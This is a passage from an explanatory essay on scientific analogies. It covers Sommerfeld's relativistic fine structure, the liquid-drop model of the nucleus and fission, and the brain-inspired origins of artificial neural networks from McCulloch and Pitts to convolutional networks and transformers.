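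Sommerfeld then added relativity. An electron in a long, narrow ellipse moves fastest near the nucleus, and in the language of the time its mass increases there. The ellipse no longer closes but slowly turns, and the electron traces a rosette. In 1916 he found that the energy, including the mc² that the electron has at rest, is

E = mc² [1 + α²Z²/(n_r + √(n_φ² − α²Z²))²]^(−1/2)

where α is about 1/137. For n = 2 the circle (n_φ = 2, n_r = 0) and the ellipse (n_φ = 1, n_r = 1) now differ by about 0.000045 electronvolts. This would put the two parts of the red line about 0.016 nanometres apart, and smaller splittings in the third level bring them closer together. Houston's measurements are 0.014 nanometres apart.

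Friedrich Paschen measured the splitting in ionised helium, where it is 16 times as large as in hydrogen. Walther Gerlach recalled that Paschen, who had doubted relativity until then, announced that it existed "as of today".

In 1925 physicists learned that the electron has *spin*, an angular momentum that does not come from its motion through space. Paul Dirac's relativistic theory of 1928 includes spin and has no orbits. When physicists solved his equation for hydrogen later that year, they got Sommerfeld's formula.

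### Luck, cancelling errors or shared structure

Suslov (2024), in *The "Sommerfeld Puzzle" and Its Extensions*, reports that Werner Heisenberg called the agreement a miracle and Erwin Schrödinger called it an accident. Most physicists who have written about it side with Schrödinger. The usual explanation is that Sommerfeld left out both the wave behaviour of electrons and their spin, and that the two errors cancel.

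Adding the missing parts, waves and spin, one at a time shows how they cancel. Schrödinger's relativistic wave equation has waves but no spin. It gives a formula like Sommerfeld's, but with l + ½ in place of n_φ, where l is 0, 1, 2 and so on. For the second level, this replaces 1 and 2 with ½ and 1½. The splitting depends on the difference between their reciprocals, which is 4/3 instead of 1/2, so it is 8/3 times too large. *Old Quantum Mechanics by Bohr and Sommerfeld from a Modern Perspective* (2025) gives the same factor. Spin changes the angular momentum by half a unit, up or down, which makes l + ½ a whole number again. Sommerfeld's numbers were already whole because he had left out both the half from the waves and the half from spin.

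Others have looked for a deeper reason in symmetry. Under an inverse-square force, an elliptical orbit keeps its orientation, and this extra symmetry is why Bohr's levels depend on n alone, in both the old theory and the new. But relativity makes the ellipse turn, so this symmetry cannot explain the fine structure. In 1983 the physicist Lawrence Biedenharn found a closer parallel. Sommerfeld had described the resulting rosette in a rotating frame, in which it becomes a closed ellipse. Biedenharn showed that a matching change of variables in Dirac's theory hides the spin in the same way.

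The case matters to philosophers because of scientific realism, the view that a theory's success in prediction is a reason to think it at least partly true. In *Historical Magic in Old Quantum Theory?*, Vickers (2010) argued that realists almost certainly cannot explain Sommerfeld's success by the truth of his assumptions. He changed his mind in *Disarming the Ultimate Historical Challenge to Scientific Realism* (2018). There he first considers the simpler energy levels, calculated without relativity. If errors cancelled in that calculation, correcting one of them should make the answer wrong. Modern theory adds ½ to each of Sommerfeld's whole numbers, but making this change in the old calculation leaves the energies the same, because n_r + n_φ + 1 is still a whole number. So there was no error to cancel, and the wave behaviour that Sommerfeld missed makes no difference to those levels.

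Following Biedenharn, Vickers argues that the precession of the orbit plays the same role in Sommerfeld's account of the fine structure as spin does in Dirac's, and that both follow from making the theory relativistic. Dirac did not add spin as a separate assumption, so one cannot remove it from his equation to see what error remains. Vickers concludes that Sommerfeld had enough of the right mathematical structure to get the correct fine structure, even though his physical picture was wrong.

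Vickers's argument is convincing for Bohr's levels but weaker for the fine structure. The half-integer corrections do not drop out there, because the energy depends on n_φ separately, and Schrödinger's relativistic wave equation, which leaves out spin, gives the wrong fine structure. Vickers can reply that this equation is not the right relativistic theory of the electron, but Sommerfeld's theory was not either. Biedenharn's parallel may explain why the errors cancel exactly, but Sommerfeld could not have known about it, so for him the result was still partly luck.

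Sommerfeld's success was also less complete than physicists often suggest. His formula gives the energy levels, but to predict spectral lines he needed to know which jumps between levels occur. Vickers cites Kragh's count of six versions of the theory that differed only in their rules for these jumps, and none fitted the measurements perfectly.

### Where the orbits fail

A neutral helium atom has two electrons, and Bohr put them on opposite sides of one circular orbit. With modern constants, his model gives 28.9 electronvolts as the energy needed to remove one electron, but the measured value is 24.6. More elaborate orbits did not solve the problem, and physicists could not explain helium's spectrum until they had quantum mechanics.

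The orbital theory also predicted that a magnetic field would split a spectral line into three, but sodium's two yellow lines split into four and six. Physicists called this the *anomalous Zeeman effect* and later explained it by the electron's spin.

Even in hydrogen, the lowest orbit is wrong. Bohr's third rule gives it one unit of angular momentum, h/2π, but in quantum mechanics an electron in this state has no orbital angular momentum. The mistake was hard to detect because the effects of spin could be mistaken for those of orbital motion. In 1922 Otto Stern and Walther Gerlach sent a beam of silver atoms through an uneven magnetic field, and it split in two. The split is caused by the spin of silver's outer electron, which has no orbital angular momentum, but physicists took it as support for Sommerfeld's theory, in which an orbit can take only certain orientations in a field.

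*The Birth of Quantum Mechanics* (2025) quotes the historian Max Jammer, who called the theory at this stage "a lamentable hodgepodge" of hypotheses and recipes. In 1925 Heisenberg gave up orbits and built a new theory on observable quantities, such as the frequencies of light. The success with hydrogen had made the orbits look more trustworthy than they were. Bohr wrote to a colleague in January 1926 that physicists would not have been tempted to apply mechanics so crudely without such an exact match with experiment.

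The parts of Bohr's theory have had different fates:

| Part of the theory | Where Bohr got it | In quantum mechanics |
|---|---|---|
| A heavy nucleus that attracts electrons by an inverse-square force | Rutherford's atom | kept |
| A nucleus that moves slightly as well | planetary mechanics | kept, as the reduced mass |
| An electron with a definite path | planetary mechanics | dropped, except as an approximation |
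| A fixed set of energies | his own rule, using Planck's constant | kept |
| Light whose frequency depends on the difference between two energies | his own rule, using Planck's constant | kept |
| Angular momentum that starts at one unit | his own rule, after Nicholson | corrected to start at zero |

The planetary analogy gave Bohr the force and the mechanics he needed to calculate numbers from his rules. But the rules contradict the analogy, since a planet can have any energy and does not jump between orbits.

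Physicists still use orbits in *semiclassical* methods, which combine ordinary mechanics with a few facts about waves. For a motion that swings back and forth between two turning points, the modern condition is

∮ p dq = (n + ½)h

where q is the position and p the momentum. The extra half comes from the way a wave behaves at the turning points. If physicists also allow for spin, they can derive Sommerfeld's formula from Dirac's equation in this way. The orbits in these calculations are a means of finding approximate energies, and they generally work best when n is large. In the early 1990s physicists obtained good values even for helium. In one of the most important orbits they used, the two electrons stay on opposite sides of the nucleus and take turns falling straight towards it.

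## How the liquid-drop model of the nucleus explained fission

Bohr's 1913 model of the atom depended on the charge and mass of the nucleus but not on its internal structure. At the end of 1928 George Gamow, a Russian physicist visiting Bohr's institute in Copenhagen, proposed that a nucleus is something like a drop of water. Ten years later physicists used the comparison to explain how a neutron can split a uranium nucleus in two, and they still use terms derived from it in calculations of nuclear masses and fission.

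### Why a nucleus resembles a drop

A large drop of water has the same density as a small one, and evaporating two grams takes about twice as much heat as evaporating one. This is because each molecule attracts only its near neighbours, so it makes little difference how many more molecules lie beyond them. Pearson (2015), in *On the belated discovery of fission*, explains that measurements suggested something similar for nuclei. They all have about the same density, so a nucleus with A particles has a radius of

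R = r₀A^(1/3)

where r₀ is about 1.2 femtometres (a femtometre is a millionth of a nanometre). The *binding energy*, which is the energy needed to pull a nucleus completely apart, is also roughly proportional to A. If every particle attracted every other, doubling the number of particles would roughly quadruple the binding energy.

Nobody had yet discovered the neutron, so Gamow filled his drop with alpha particles. His predictions were reasonably accurate only for the lighter elements, and he got stuck when he tried to add the electrons that physicists then believed nuclei contained. Other physicists took up the model anyway. Nyrup's *A Pursuit Worthiness Account of Analogies in Science* treats this as a case where an analogy made an idea worth pursuing before there was much reason to believe it.

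After James Chadwick discovered the neutron in 1932, Werner Heisenberg rebuilt the theory with protons and neutrons, and in 1935 his student Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker published a formula for the binding energy. Mumpower (2026), in *Nuclear fission*, gives it as

B = a_V A − a_S A^(2/3) − a_C Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) − a_sym (A − 2Z)²/A + δ

where Z is the number of protons. In millions of electronvolts (MeV), the fitted constants are about 15.5, 16.8, 0.72 and 23. Uranium-235 has 92 protons and 143 neutrons, which gives:

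| Term | Where it comes from | Uranium-235 (MeV) |
|---|---|---|
| Volume, a_V A | the drop: each particle attracts its near neighbours | +3,643 |
| Surface, a_S A^(2/3) | the drop: particles at the surface have fewer neighbours | −640 |
| Coulomb, a_C Z(Z − 1)/A^(1/3) | electric charge: all the protons repel each other | −977 |
| Symmetry, a_sym (A − 2Z)²/A | quantum theory: an excess of neutrons must occupy higher energy levels | −255 |
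| Pairing, δ | quantum theory: like particles bind more tightly in pairs | 0 |

The symmetry term reflects the Pauli principle, which forbids two identical particles from occupying the same quantum state. The pairing term is positive if the numbers of protons and neutrons are both even, negative if both are odd, and zero otherwise. For uranium-235, the terms add up to 1,771 MeV, or 7.5 MeV per particle, while the measured value is about 7.6 MeV per particle.

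### A drop that evaporates

In 1936 Bohr also used the comparison to explain how heavy nuclei absorb slow neutrons. Experiments had shown that they do so much more readily at certain sharply defined energies. According to the uncertainty principle, such sharp energies mean that the neutron stays in the nucleus for about 10⁻¹⁶ seconds, whereas it could fly straight through in about 10⁻²¹ seconds. Bohr concluded that the neutron collides with the particles inside and shares its energy among all of them, forming a *compound nucleus*. Eventually one particle gains enough energy by chance to escape, as a molecule evaporates from a warm drop.

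Weizsäcker's formula gives the energy of a nucleus in terms of its size and charge. Bohr made the liquid-drop analogy more material by also assuming that the particles in the nucleus constantly jostle each other, as molecules do in a liquid.

### How barium led Meitner and Frisch to fission

From 1934 Enrico Fermi's group in Rome, and later groups in Paris and Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons. They found a confusing number of radioactive products and took many of them for new elements heavier than uranium. Nobody had ever seen a neutron knock anything larger than an alpha particle out of a nucleus, and Gamow's theory of alpha decay seemed to explain why. A fragment has to get through a barrier created by electrical repulsion, which is much harder for a large fragment. Pearson reports that for uranium hit by slow neutrons, the theory predicts that a split into equal halves is 10⁻⁴⁵³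 times as likely as the ejection of an alpha particle.

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann showed in Berlin that one product of bombarding uranium with neutrons was barium, which has only 56 protons. Hahn wrote about it to the physicist Lise Meitner, who had worked with them until she fled Germany that summer. Stuewer's *The Meitner-Frisch Interpretation of Nuclear Fission* describes how she discussed the letter over Christmas in the Swedish town of Kungälv with her nephew Otto Robert Frisch, who worked at Bohr's institute. Meitner was sure Hahn had not made a mistake. They agreed that a neutron could not have chipped so much off a nucleus or cracked it apart. Meitner then drew a large circle with a smaller one inside it, which Frisch recognised as the end view of a dumbbell, the shape of a stretched drop with a narrow waist.

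In *Disintegration of Uranium by Neutrons* (1939), Meitner and Frisch argued that electric charge weakens the surface tension of a nucleus, which might vanish at around 100 protons. Uranium has 92, so it should hold its shape only weakly, and the energy from capturing a neutron might be enough to split it.

Meitner and Frisch calculated the energy released in two ways. Meitner used the measured masses of nuclei, which she knew almost by heart. Particles in medium-sized nuclei are more tightly bound than those in uranium by about 0.9 MeV each, which for 236 particles comes to a little over 200 MeV. Frisch started from the repulsion between the two halves. With the nuclear radius that physicists accepted in 1939, two touching spheres with 46 protons each would fly apart with about 210 MeV of energy.

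The close agreement was partly luck. With the modern radius, touching spheres would release about 260 MeV, but Mumpower gives the fragments' actual kinetic energy as 168 MeV. The nucleus stretches before it breaks, so the charges are farther apart than in touching spheres. Neutrons, gamma rays and later radioactive decay account for most of the rest of the 200 MeV.

Neither calculation requires the nucleus to be liquid. The mass calculation applies to any process that turns uranium into two medium-sized nuclei, and the repulsion calculation uses only their charges and the distance between them. The drop model explained how one nucleus could become two. Gamow's theory of alpha decay assumed that the escaping fragment already existed inside the nucleus, whereas in the drop model the two fragments form gradually as the whole nucleus stretches.

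Frisch went back to Copenhagen and soon detected the large electrical pulses that the fragments produce. He took the name *fission* from biology, where it means the division of a cell.

### Why uranium does not split by itself at once

The mass formula shows where the energy comes from. If uranium-236 splits into equal halves, the volume and symmetry terms stay the same. The surface energy rises by 167 MeV because two small drops have more surface than one large drop, but the electrical energy falls by 368 MeV. The split therefore releases 201 MeV, which makes it puzzling that any uranium remains.

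Bohr and Wheeler (1939), in *The Mechanism of Nuclear Fission*, worked out what happens on the way. Suppose a drop becomes longer along one axis by a small fraction α and narrower across the middle by half that fraction. Its surface energy E_S and electrical energy E_C become approximately

E_S(1 + 2α²/5) and E_C(1 − α²/5)

Stretching a uranium-235 nucleus to α = 0.1 raises its surface energy by 2.6 MeV and lowers its electrical energy by 2.0 MeV. The stretch therefore takes 0.6 MeV, and surface tension pulls the drop back. Electrical repulsion exceeds surface tension only when the drop is much more distorted.

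Surface tension fails to restore the sphere when E_C is at least twice E_S. Since E_S grows as A^(2/3) and E_C roughly as Z²/A^(1/3), their ratio depends on

Z²/A

For uranium-235 this is 92²/235, or 36.0. The constants in the mass formula above put the critical value at about 47, and Mumpower gives a range of 47 to 51. Uranium is at roughly three-quarters of the limit, so it still has a low barrier to fission.

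The physicist John Wheeler had just begun working with Bohr at Princeton. In a later recollection, Wheeler (1967), in *Mechanism of fission*, says they first had to understand how a drop could have a barrier at all, since a fluid can divide in any way one likes. They imagined every sequence of shapes leading from one drop to two. Each sequence has a point of highest energy, and the lowest of these high points is the barrier, just as the easiest way across a mountain range is over its lowest pass. For drops close to the limit, they found its height to be

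E_f = E_S [98(1 − x)³/135 − 11,368(1 − x)⁴/34,425 + …]

where x is Z²/A divided by its critical value.

Bohr and Wheeler took the form of their law from the liquid-drop model, but used fission experiments to set the critical value of Z²/A, the square of a nucleus's charge number divided by its mass number. They did not trust the value they got from nuclear masses, which was only 17% above the figure for uranium-238. They estimated from the experiments that the barrier for uranium-239 was about 6 MeV, and worked backwards to a critical value of 47.8.

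Once they had that number, they could calculate the barriers of other nuclei. Using their surface energy of 530 MeV, the formula gives 5.3 MeV for uranium-236 and 5.9 MeV for uranium-239. They estimated that uranium-235 gains 6.4 MeV when it captures a slow neutron and becomes uranium-236, which is enough to cross the barrier. Uranium-238 gains only 5.2 MeV when it becomes uranium-239, which is not enough. This explained why slow neutrons split the rare uranium-235 but not the common uranium-238, as Bohr had already concluded from how fission varies with neutron speed. Wheeler says the theory also made it possible to predict that plutonium-239 would split in the same way. Most of the difference between 6.4 and 5.2 MeV comes from pairing, a quantum effect with no counterpart in a drop of water.

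### Whether the drop had delayed the discovery

When Frisch told Bohr about the idea in January 1939, Bohr exclaimed that they had all been fools not to see it before. Weizsäcker's formula was more than three years old and already contained the surface and electrical energies. As Pearson points out, the formula implies that splitting a uranium nucleus should release about 200 MeV, but nobody seems to have appreciated this until after the discovery of fission.

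Stuewer explains the delay by showing that physicists used the drop in two separate ways. Gamow, Heisenberg and Weizsäcker used it to calculate the masses of nuclei at rest. Bohr and his colleagues in Copenhagen used it to understand what a nucleus does with added energy, and seem never to have made much use of the mass calculations. Meitner knew the German work well and Frisch knew Bohr's, so they were able to combine the two uses in their conversation.

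Bohr's version of the analogy pointed away from fission. A warm drop loses molecules one at a time, and in 1936 Bohr expected that a nucleus given more energy would throw out several particles, and at extremely high energies would explode completely. He also abandoned the liquid analogy where it would have helped him most. In 1937 he and Fritz Kalckar considered how a nucleus might vibrate, but treated it as an elastic solid because they thought vibrations governed by surface tension were unlikely. This is surprising, since Bohr's first research had been on jets of water that break up into drops.

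Physicists missed several chances to discover fission for reasons unrelated to the liquid-drop model. In 1934 the chemist Ida Noddack suggested that uranium might be breaking into large pieces, but Fermi did not pursue the idea. According to Pearson, Fermi also wrapped a uranium sample in aluminium foil to block unwanted alpha particles, and the foil blocked the fission fragments too. Strassmann reported signs of barium in 1936, and Meitner told him to throw the results away. The belief that nuclei emit only small pieces was older than Bohr's compound nucleus and probably did more to delay the discovery. Bohr's picture of evaporation may have reinforced that belief, but there is little evidence that physicists would have found fission sooner without the liquid-drop model.

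### Where the nucleus is not a drop

The particles in a nucleus collide less often than Bohr assumed. The Pauli principle prevents many collisions because other particles already occupy the states that the colliding particles would enter. The distance a particle travels between collisions is neither very short nor very long compared with the size of the nucleus, which Wheeler calls "the great accident of nuclear physics".

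Particles that move fairly freely have separate energy levels, much as electrons in an atom do. In 1949 Maria Goeppert Mayer and Hans Jensen developed the *shell model* on this basis. It explains why nuclei are unusually stable when they have 2, 8, 20, 28, 50, 82 or 126 protons or neutrons. At these *magic numbers*, the protons or neutrons completely fill a group of levels, with a gap before the next level. Water drops do not become more stable at particular numbers of molecules, so the magic numbers belong to the negative analogy.

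The simple liquid-drop model also does not match how uranium usually splits. According to the mass formula, splitting into equal halves should release about 10 MeV more than splitting into fragments with 140 and 96 particles, yet uranium usually produces fragments of about 140 and 95, plus a few neutrons. Meitner and Frisch had expected roughly equal pieces, though they allowed that finer details of structure might affect the ratio.

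In the late 1960s the physicist Vilen Strutinsky combined the two models. One chooses a shape for the nucleus and calculates the energy levels of single particles inside it. One then adds up the energies of the occupied levels, does the same for an artificial set of levels with the gaps smoothed out, and subtracts. The difference is the *shell correction*. The total energy is

E = E_drop + δE_shell + δE_pair

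where all three terms depend on the shape. The drop supplies the smooth trend and the other terms supply the departures from it. For uranium and its neighbours, this turns the drop's single barrier into two humps with a dip between them, where a stretched nucleus can remain for a while.

Shell effects are small compared with the total energy of the nucleus but can be as large as the fission barrier. *The contrasting fission potential-energy structure of actinides and mercury isotopes* (2012) puts them at between zero and 10 MeV and reports that they can change the half-life for fission by more than ten orders of magnitude. They also affect where the periodic table ends. Mumpower says the liquid-drop model alone would put the limit near element 104, but physicists have made elements up to 118.

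Physicists took longer to explain exactly why uranium splits into unequal pieces. The heavier piece usually has more than 50 protons, although 50 is a magic number and might seem the obvious choice. Scamps and Simenel (2018), in *On the origin of asymmetric fission of actinides*, simulated the process and found that fragments become pear-shaped as they separate. Nuclei with 52 or 56 protons gain stability in that shape, while those with 50 strongly resist it.

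Bohr's mistaken belief that particles in the nucleus constantly collide had some influence on the discovery. Meitner and Frisch expected a nucleus to move like a drop because of the "close packing and strong energy exchange" of its particles. But calculating the fission barrier requires only a fixed density, energy that increases with surface area, and repulsion between charges. A nucleus shares these properties with a charged drop even if its particles rarely collide, so the collisions made the drop model more believable but were not an assumption the calculation relied on. Adding nuclear shells makes the model less idealised, which leaves the estimated energy release of 200 MeV almost unchanged but overturns the prediction that the nucleus splits into equal halves.

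### The drop in current calculations

Ye and Wan (2026) report in *Interpretable hybrid nuclear mass prediction based on term-by-term model discrepancies* that models based only on the drop and other bulk properties typically miss measured binding energies by 1 to 3 MeV. With shell and pairing corrections, the typical error falls to between 0.3 and 0.5 MeV. An error of 3 MeV is less than 0.2% of uranium's binding energy, but half the height of its fission barrier. Ye and Wan start from two models that both contain volume, surface and electrical terms, and train a neural network to set the weight of each model for each nucleus. The combination has a typical error of 0.232 MeV, smaller than that of either model alone.

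Physicists still start with the liquid-drop model when they calculate fission fragments. *Sensitivity of Isotopic Fission Yields in Actinides to the Macroscopic Liquid-Drop Model* (2026) compares two liquid-drop formulas, using the same method for the shell corrections, to measure how much the choice of formula affects the predicted fragments.

Gamow's drop has also become a problem in pure mathematics. *An Old Problem Resurfaces Nonlocally*, by Choksi, Muratov and Topaloglu, describes the new results and open questions it has led to about shapes that minimise an energy, such as when a charged drop has the least energy as a single sphere. As with Tait's knots, the answers do not depend on whether a nucleus is really a liquid.

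## How brain analogies led to artificial neural networks

Artificial neural networks began as a theory of the brain. In the 1930s Nicolas Rashevsky, a physicist at the University of Chicago, and his colleagues described networks of nerve fibres with differential equations, treating each fibre's firing rate as a continuous quantity. Warren McCulloch, a neurophysiologist and psychiatrist, thought logic was the right tool. Since the 1920s he had believed that thoughts consist of tiny events that either happen or do not, and that each event amounts to a proposition about its own cause. In 1929 it occurred to him that nerve impulses might be these events. He lacked the mathematics to develop the idea until he met Walter Pitts, a teenage runaway who had learned logic from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap and biophysics from Rashevsky.

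### The neuron as a proposition

McCulloch and Pitts (1943), in *A Logical Calculus of the Ideas Immanent in Nervous Activity*, used logic as an analogy for the brain. A firing neuron corresponds to a true proposition, and the connections between neurons correspond to "and", "or" and "not".

In their model, time advances in equal steps. A neuron fires if the number of its excitatory connections that were active at the previous step reaches its *threshold* and none of its inhibitory connections were active. A neuron with a threshold of two and one excitatory connection from each of neurons A and B fires only when both have fired, so it computes A AND B. With two excitatory connections from each, it fires when either has fired, so it computes A OR B. With two excitatory connections from A and an inhibitory one from B, it computes A AND NOT B.

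No single neuron of this kind can compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of A and B is true. That holds even if the inputs can have any weights w_A and w_B, positive or negative, and the neuron fires when the total weight of its active inputs reaches a threshold θ. It must not fire when neither input does, so θ is greater than zero. It must fire for A alone and for B alone, so w_A and w_B are each at least θ. Their sum is then at least 2θ, so the neuron wrongly fires when both inputs do. An inhibitory input that blocks all firing doesn't help, because it could never fire the neuron by itself. Three neurons can compute exclusive-or if one computes A AND NOT B, another computes B AND NOT A, and the third combines their outputs with OR.

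McCulloch and Pitts applied the method to an illusion in which a cold object can feel hot if it touches the skin for a moment, but feels cold if it stays there. In their net, the neuron for heat fires if the heat receptor fires, or if the cold receptor fires once and then stops. The neuron for cold fires if the cold receptor fires twice in a row. They pointed out that other assumptions about the receptors would lead to different nets with the same illusion, so they had found a possible mechanism but hadn't shown it was the real one.

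### What the paper proved and what it assumed

McCulloch and Pitts proved that for any net without loops, one can write a logical formula for when each neuron fires. They also proved that one can build a loop-free net that matches a given formula, as long as the formula is false whenever all the inputs have been silent. This condition is needed because no neuron in the model fires without stimulation.

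McCulloch and Pitts said it was "easily shown" that their neural nets, if given a tape, can compute anything a Turing machine can. (A Turing machine is Alan Turing's idealised computer of 1936, which reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape.) They gave no proof, and they expected nets without a tape to compute less. People often credit them with proving the result even for nets without a tape, but Piccinini (2004), in *The First Computational Theory of Mind and Brain*, shows that they did not. McCulloch himself later spread the stronger version in a letter.

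They knew that their neuron was a simplification:

| Assumption | What McCulloch and Pitts knew | Later neuroscience |
|---|---|---|
| A neuron fires fully or not at all | most physiologists accepted it | true of impulses, but some neurons, including most in the retina, signal by graded voltages |
| A fixed number of inputs fires it | a neuron is harder or easier to fire just after an impulse | the effect of an input also depends on its strength and position |
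| All neurons keep to the same time steps | it made the mathematics discrete | neurons have no common clock |
| One inhibitory input prevents firing | experiments had not settled it | inhibition usually makes firing less likely without ruling it out |
| Connections never change | learning changes them | learning changes them in many ways |

They also showed that some of these simplifications matter less than one might expect. For example, if inhibition only raises the threshold, one can build a different net that gives the same results, perhaps with a longer delay. Even a net that learns has an equivalent with fixed connections, in which activity circulating round a loop serves as the memory. They said they did not think learning really works this way.

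These were deliberate idealisations. The false analogy was the further claim that each impulse is a proposition with a meaning, so that the logic of the net explains thought. McCulloch believed that this solved part of the problem of how mind and body are related. Piccinini objects that impulses do not acquire meaning by resembling inferences in form, and he doubts that anyone would defend the claim today. The claim was McCulloch's reason for wanting a logic of neurons, but the theorems do not depend on it, because they hold for any devices that obey the five rules.

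Neurophysiologists mostly ignored the theory because it made no predictions they could test. McCulloch and Pitts did not use it directly in their later experiments either.

### Computer circuits and finite automata

In 1945 the mathematician John von Neumann wrote a plan for an electronic computer, the *First Draft of a Report on the EDVAC*. He drew its circuits using idealised neurons in the style of McCulloch and Pitts, whose paper, according to the magazine Communications of the ACM, was the only work he cited. This reversed the analogy by using the neuron as a model for the machine. The assumptions that fail for brains hold for digital computers because engineers build the machines so that each element is either on or off, a clock keeps the elements in step, and the wiring stays fixed.

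McCulloch and Pitts's neurons gave von Neumann a convenient notation, but engineers would almost certainly have managed to design computers without them. Piccinini credits McCulloch and Pitts with inspiring *logic design*, the method of building computer circuits from small units for AND, OR and NOT. Engineers already had another route to it, because in 1938 the American engineer Claude Shannon had published a way of analysing electrical switches with the same logic, without reference to the brain.

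The debt is clearer in the theory of *finite automata*, machines with a limited number of internal states. In the summer of 1951 the logician Stephen Kleene asked which patterns in its past inputs a net can recognise. *Representation of Events in Nerve Nets and Finite Automata* (Kleene, 1951) begins with patterns of fixed length. Two input neurons observed over three moments have 2⁶, or 64, possible histories. Kleene showed that for any set of these histories, each including at least one firing, there is a net with a neuron that fires two steps later if and only if one of them has occurred.

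For longer input histories, Kleene defined *regular events*, patterns built from simple ones by putting them in sequence, allowing alternatives, and repeating a pattern any number of times. Nets with loops can recognise these patterns, and no machine with finitely many states can recognise any others. A net can therefore tell whether it has received an odd or an even number of impulses, which takes only two states. But it cannot check whether a run of impulses of any length is followed by an equally long silence, because it would have to count without limit. Programmers now search text with *regular expressions*, which descend from Kleene's notation.

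Kleene did not need the neurons to be realistic, and wrote that it was "not plausible" that any model of this kind fits real ones exactly. He found McCulloch and Pitts's treatment of loops so obscure that he worked out his own, but they had given him a precise object to study and a good question about it. In *Finite Automata and Their Decision Problems*, Rabin and Scott list nerve nets among the first definitions of a finite automaton and name Kleene as a particular influence.

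### What the frog's eye sends to the brain

In 1959 McCulloch and Pitts helped produce evidence against their own 1943 picture of the brain. With Jerome Lettvin and Humberto Maturana, they recorded from single fibres of a frog's optic nerve while moving objects in front of the animal, and published the results as *What the Frog's Eye Tells the Frog's Brain*. They found several types of fibre that each responded to a pattern. One type responded to edges, another to a general dimming, and another to small dark objects moving across the view as a fly does. The 1943 picture would suggest that the eye sends the brain simple signals, such as light or dark at each point, and that the brain combines them by logic.

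So the retina had already done much of the processing that the theory assigned to the brain. The experiment counted against the idea that perception starts from simple propositions and proceeds by logic. It did not refute the idea that a neuron's firing can stand for something, and a fibre that responds to fly-like objects may even be a better example of this than a single light receptor. Lettvin later recalled that the result convinced Pitts that logic was less central to the brain than Pitts had hoped. Lettvin was a close friend of Pitts, but Piccinini has found errors in his other claims about this history. For example, Lettvin said that neither McCulloch nor Pitts knew Turing's work in 1943, although their paper refers to it.

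### Perceptrons and how they learn

The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt dropped the assumption that connections never change. He thought symbolic logic was poorly suited to describing the brain, because nobody knows the brain's exact wiring, which differs from one animal to another. His *perceptron* of 1958 adds up weighted inputs, compares the total with a threshold, and adjusts the weights when it makes a mistake. He built a version with 400 light sensors that learned to tell simple shapes apart.

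The learning rule is

w ← w + η(t − y)x and θ ← θ − η(t − y)

where x is an input, w its weight, y the unit's output, t the correct output and η the size of the step. Suppose a unit is learning AND, with weights of 0.3 and 0.4, a threshold of 1 and a step of 0.2. When both inputs are 1, the total is 0.7, so the unit outputs 0 when it should output 1. Both weights therefore rise by 0.2, to 0.5 and 0.6, and the threshold falls to 0.8. The total is now 1.1 and the unit fires. Either input alone gives less than 0.8, so after this one correction it computes AND correctly.

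If any set of weights gives the right answer for every example, the perceptron learning rule finds such a set after a finite number of corrections. The proof uses geometry and requires no assumptions about brains.

But sometimes no such weights exist, as with exclusive-or. In *Perceptrons* (1969), Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert studied machines in which one trainable unit combines the outputs of many fixed detectors, each of which receives input from part of an image. They proved that such a machine can tell whether the number of black points is odd or even only if at least one detector receives input from every point. They knew that more layers could overcome such limits, but nobody had a good way to train them, and they suspected that adding layers would be unproductive.

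### Backpropagation and Crick's objection

When a network with several layers gives a wrong answer, the difficulty is to decide which of the inner connections to change. *Backpropagation* solves this with calculus. It replaces the sharp threshold with a smooth function f, so that a small change in any weight causes a small change in the output. Each unit j then receives an error signal

δ_j = f′(a_j) Σ_k w_kj δ_k

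where a_j is the unit's total input, δ_k is the error signal of a unit k in the next layer, and w_kj is the weight of the connection from j to k. A unit thus gets more of the blame if it has strong connections to units with large errors. The weight of each connection into j then changes in proportion to δ_j multiplied by the signal that the connection carried. Several people found versions of this method. David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams made it widely known in 1986, when they showed that inner units trained in this way learn useful features.

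In *The recent excitement about neural networks* (1989), Francis Crick, who had turned to neuroscience after co-discovering the structure of DNA, argued that the brain probably does not learn by backpropagation. The method uses each connection weight twice, once to send a signal forward and once to send an error back. A real nerve fibre carries impulses in one direction, and nothing suggested that error signals could travel back along it fast enough. If the errors travelled along separate return connections, the strengths of those connections would need to match the forward ones.

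Later work has weakened the last part of Crick's objection. In 2016 Timothy Lillicrap and colleagues sent the errors back through fixed random connections, and their networks still learned, because the forward weights gradually adapted to the random ones. Such methods have done less well than backpropagation on hard image tasks, and how the brain determines which connections contributed to an error remains an open question. Crick's objection matters to anyone who uses a trained network as a theory of the brain, but it gives engineers no reason to stop using backpropagation, which works because the calculus is correct.

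### From the cat's visual cortex to convolutional networks

Neuroscience's contribution is clearest in networks that recognise images. From the late 1950s, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded the activity of single cells in the visual cortex of cats. They found *simple cells*, which respond to a bar or edge at a particular angle and place, and *complex cells*, which respond to a bar or edge at a particular angle anywhere within a small area. They suggested that a complex cell receives signals from many simple cells that respond to the same angle in slightly different places.

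In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into the *neocognitron*, a network for recognising written characters. One layer of units detects features, and the next responds if a feature appears anywhere nearby. He repeated this pair of layers several times, so later units respond to larger, more complicated shapes wherever they appear.

Fukushima also made all the units that look for the same feature use the same weights. In a *convolutional network*, the output at position (i, j) is

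y(i, j) = f(Σ w(a, b) x(i + a, j + b))

where x is the brightness of the image and the sum runs over a small patch. The weights w(a, b) are the same at every position. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues trained such a network by backpropagation to read handwritten digits from American post. It had 64,660 connections but only 9,760 separate numbers to learn.

Sharing weights across positions in an image belongs to the negative analogy, because cells in different parts of the cortex cannot copy each other's connections. It works because a 7 is still a 7 when it moves to the left. Cats and computers both have to recognize objects despite such shifts, which is probably why a design from one was useful in the other. Detecting local features and then ignoring small shifts in position belongs to the positive analogy.

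Researchers can test how much the borrowed design matters by leaving it out. In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues applied a *transformer*, the type of network behind current language models, to images. Their network cuts an image into patches and lets every patch influence every other, with very little of the convolutional structure. When trained on about 1.3 million images, it did somewhat worse than comparable convolutional networks, but after training on about 300 million it did as well or better. The structure taken from the cortex is therefore useful, but enough data can replace it.

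### How far present models resemble brains

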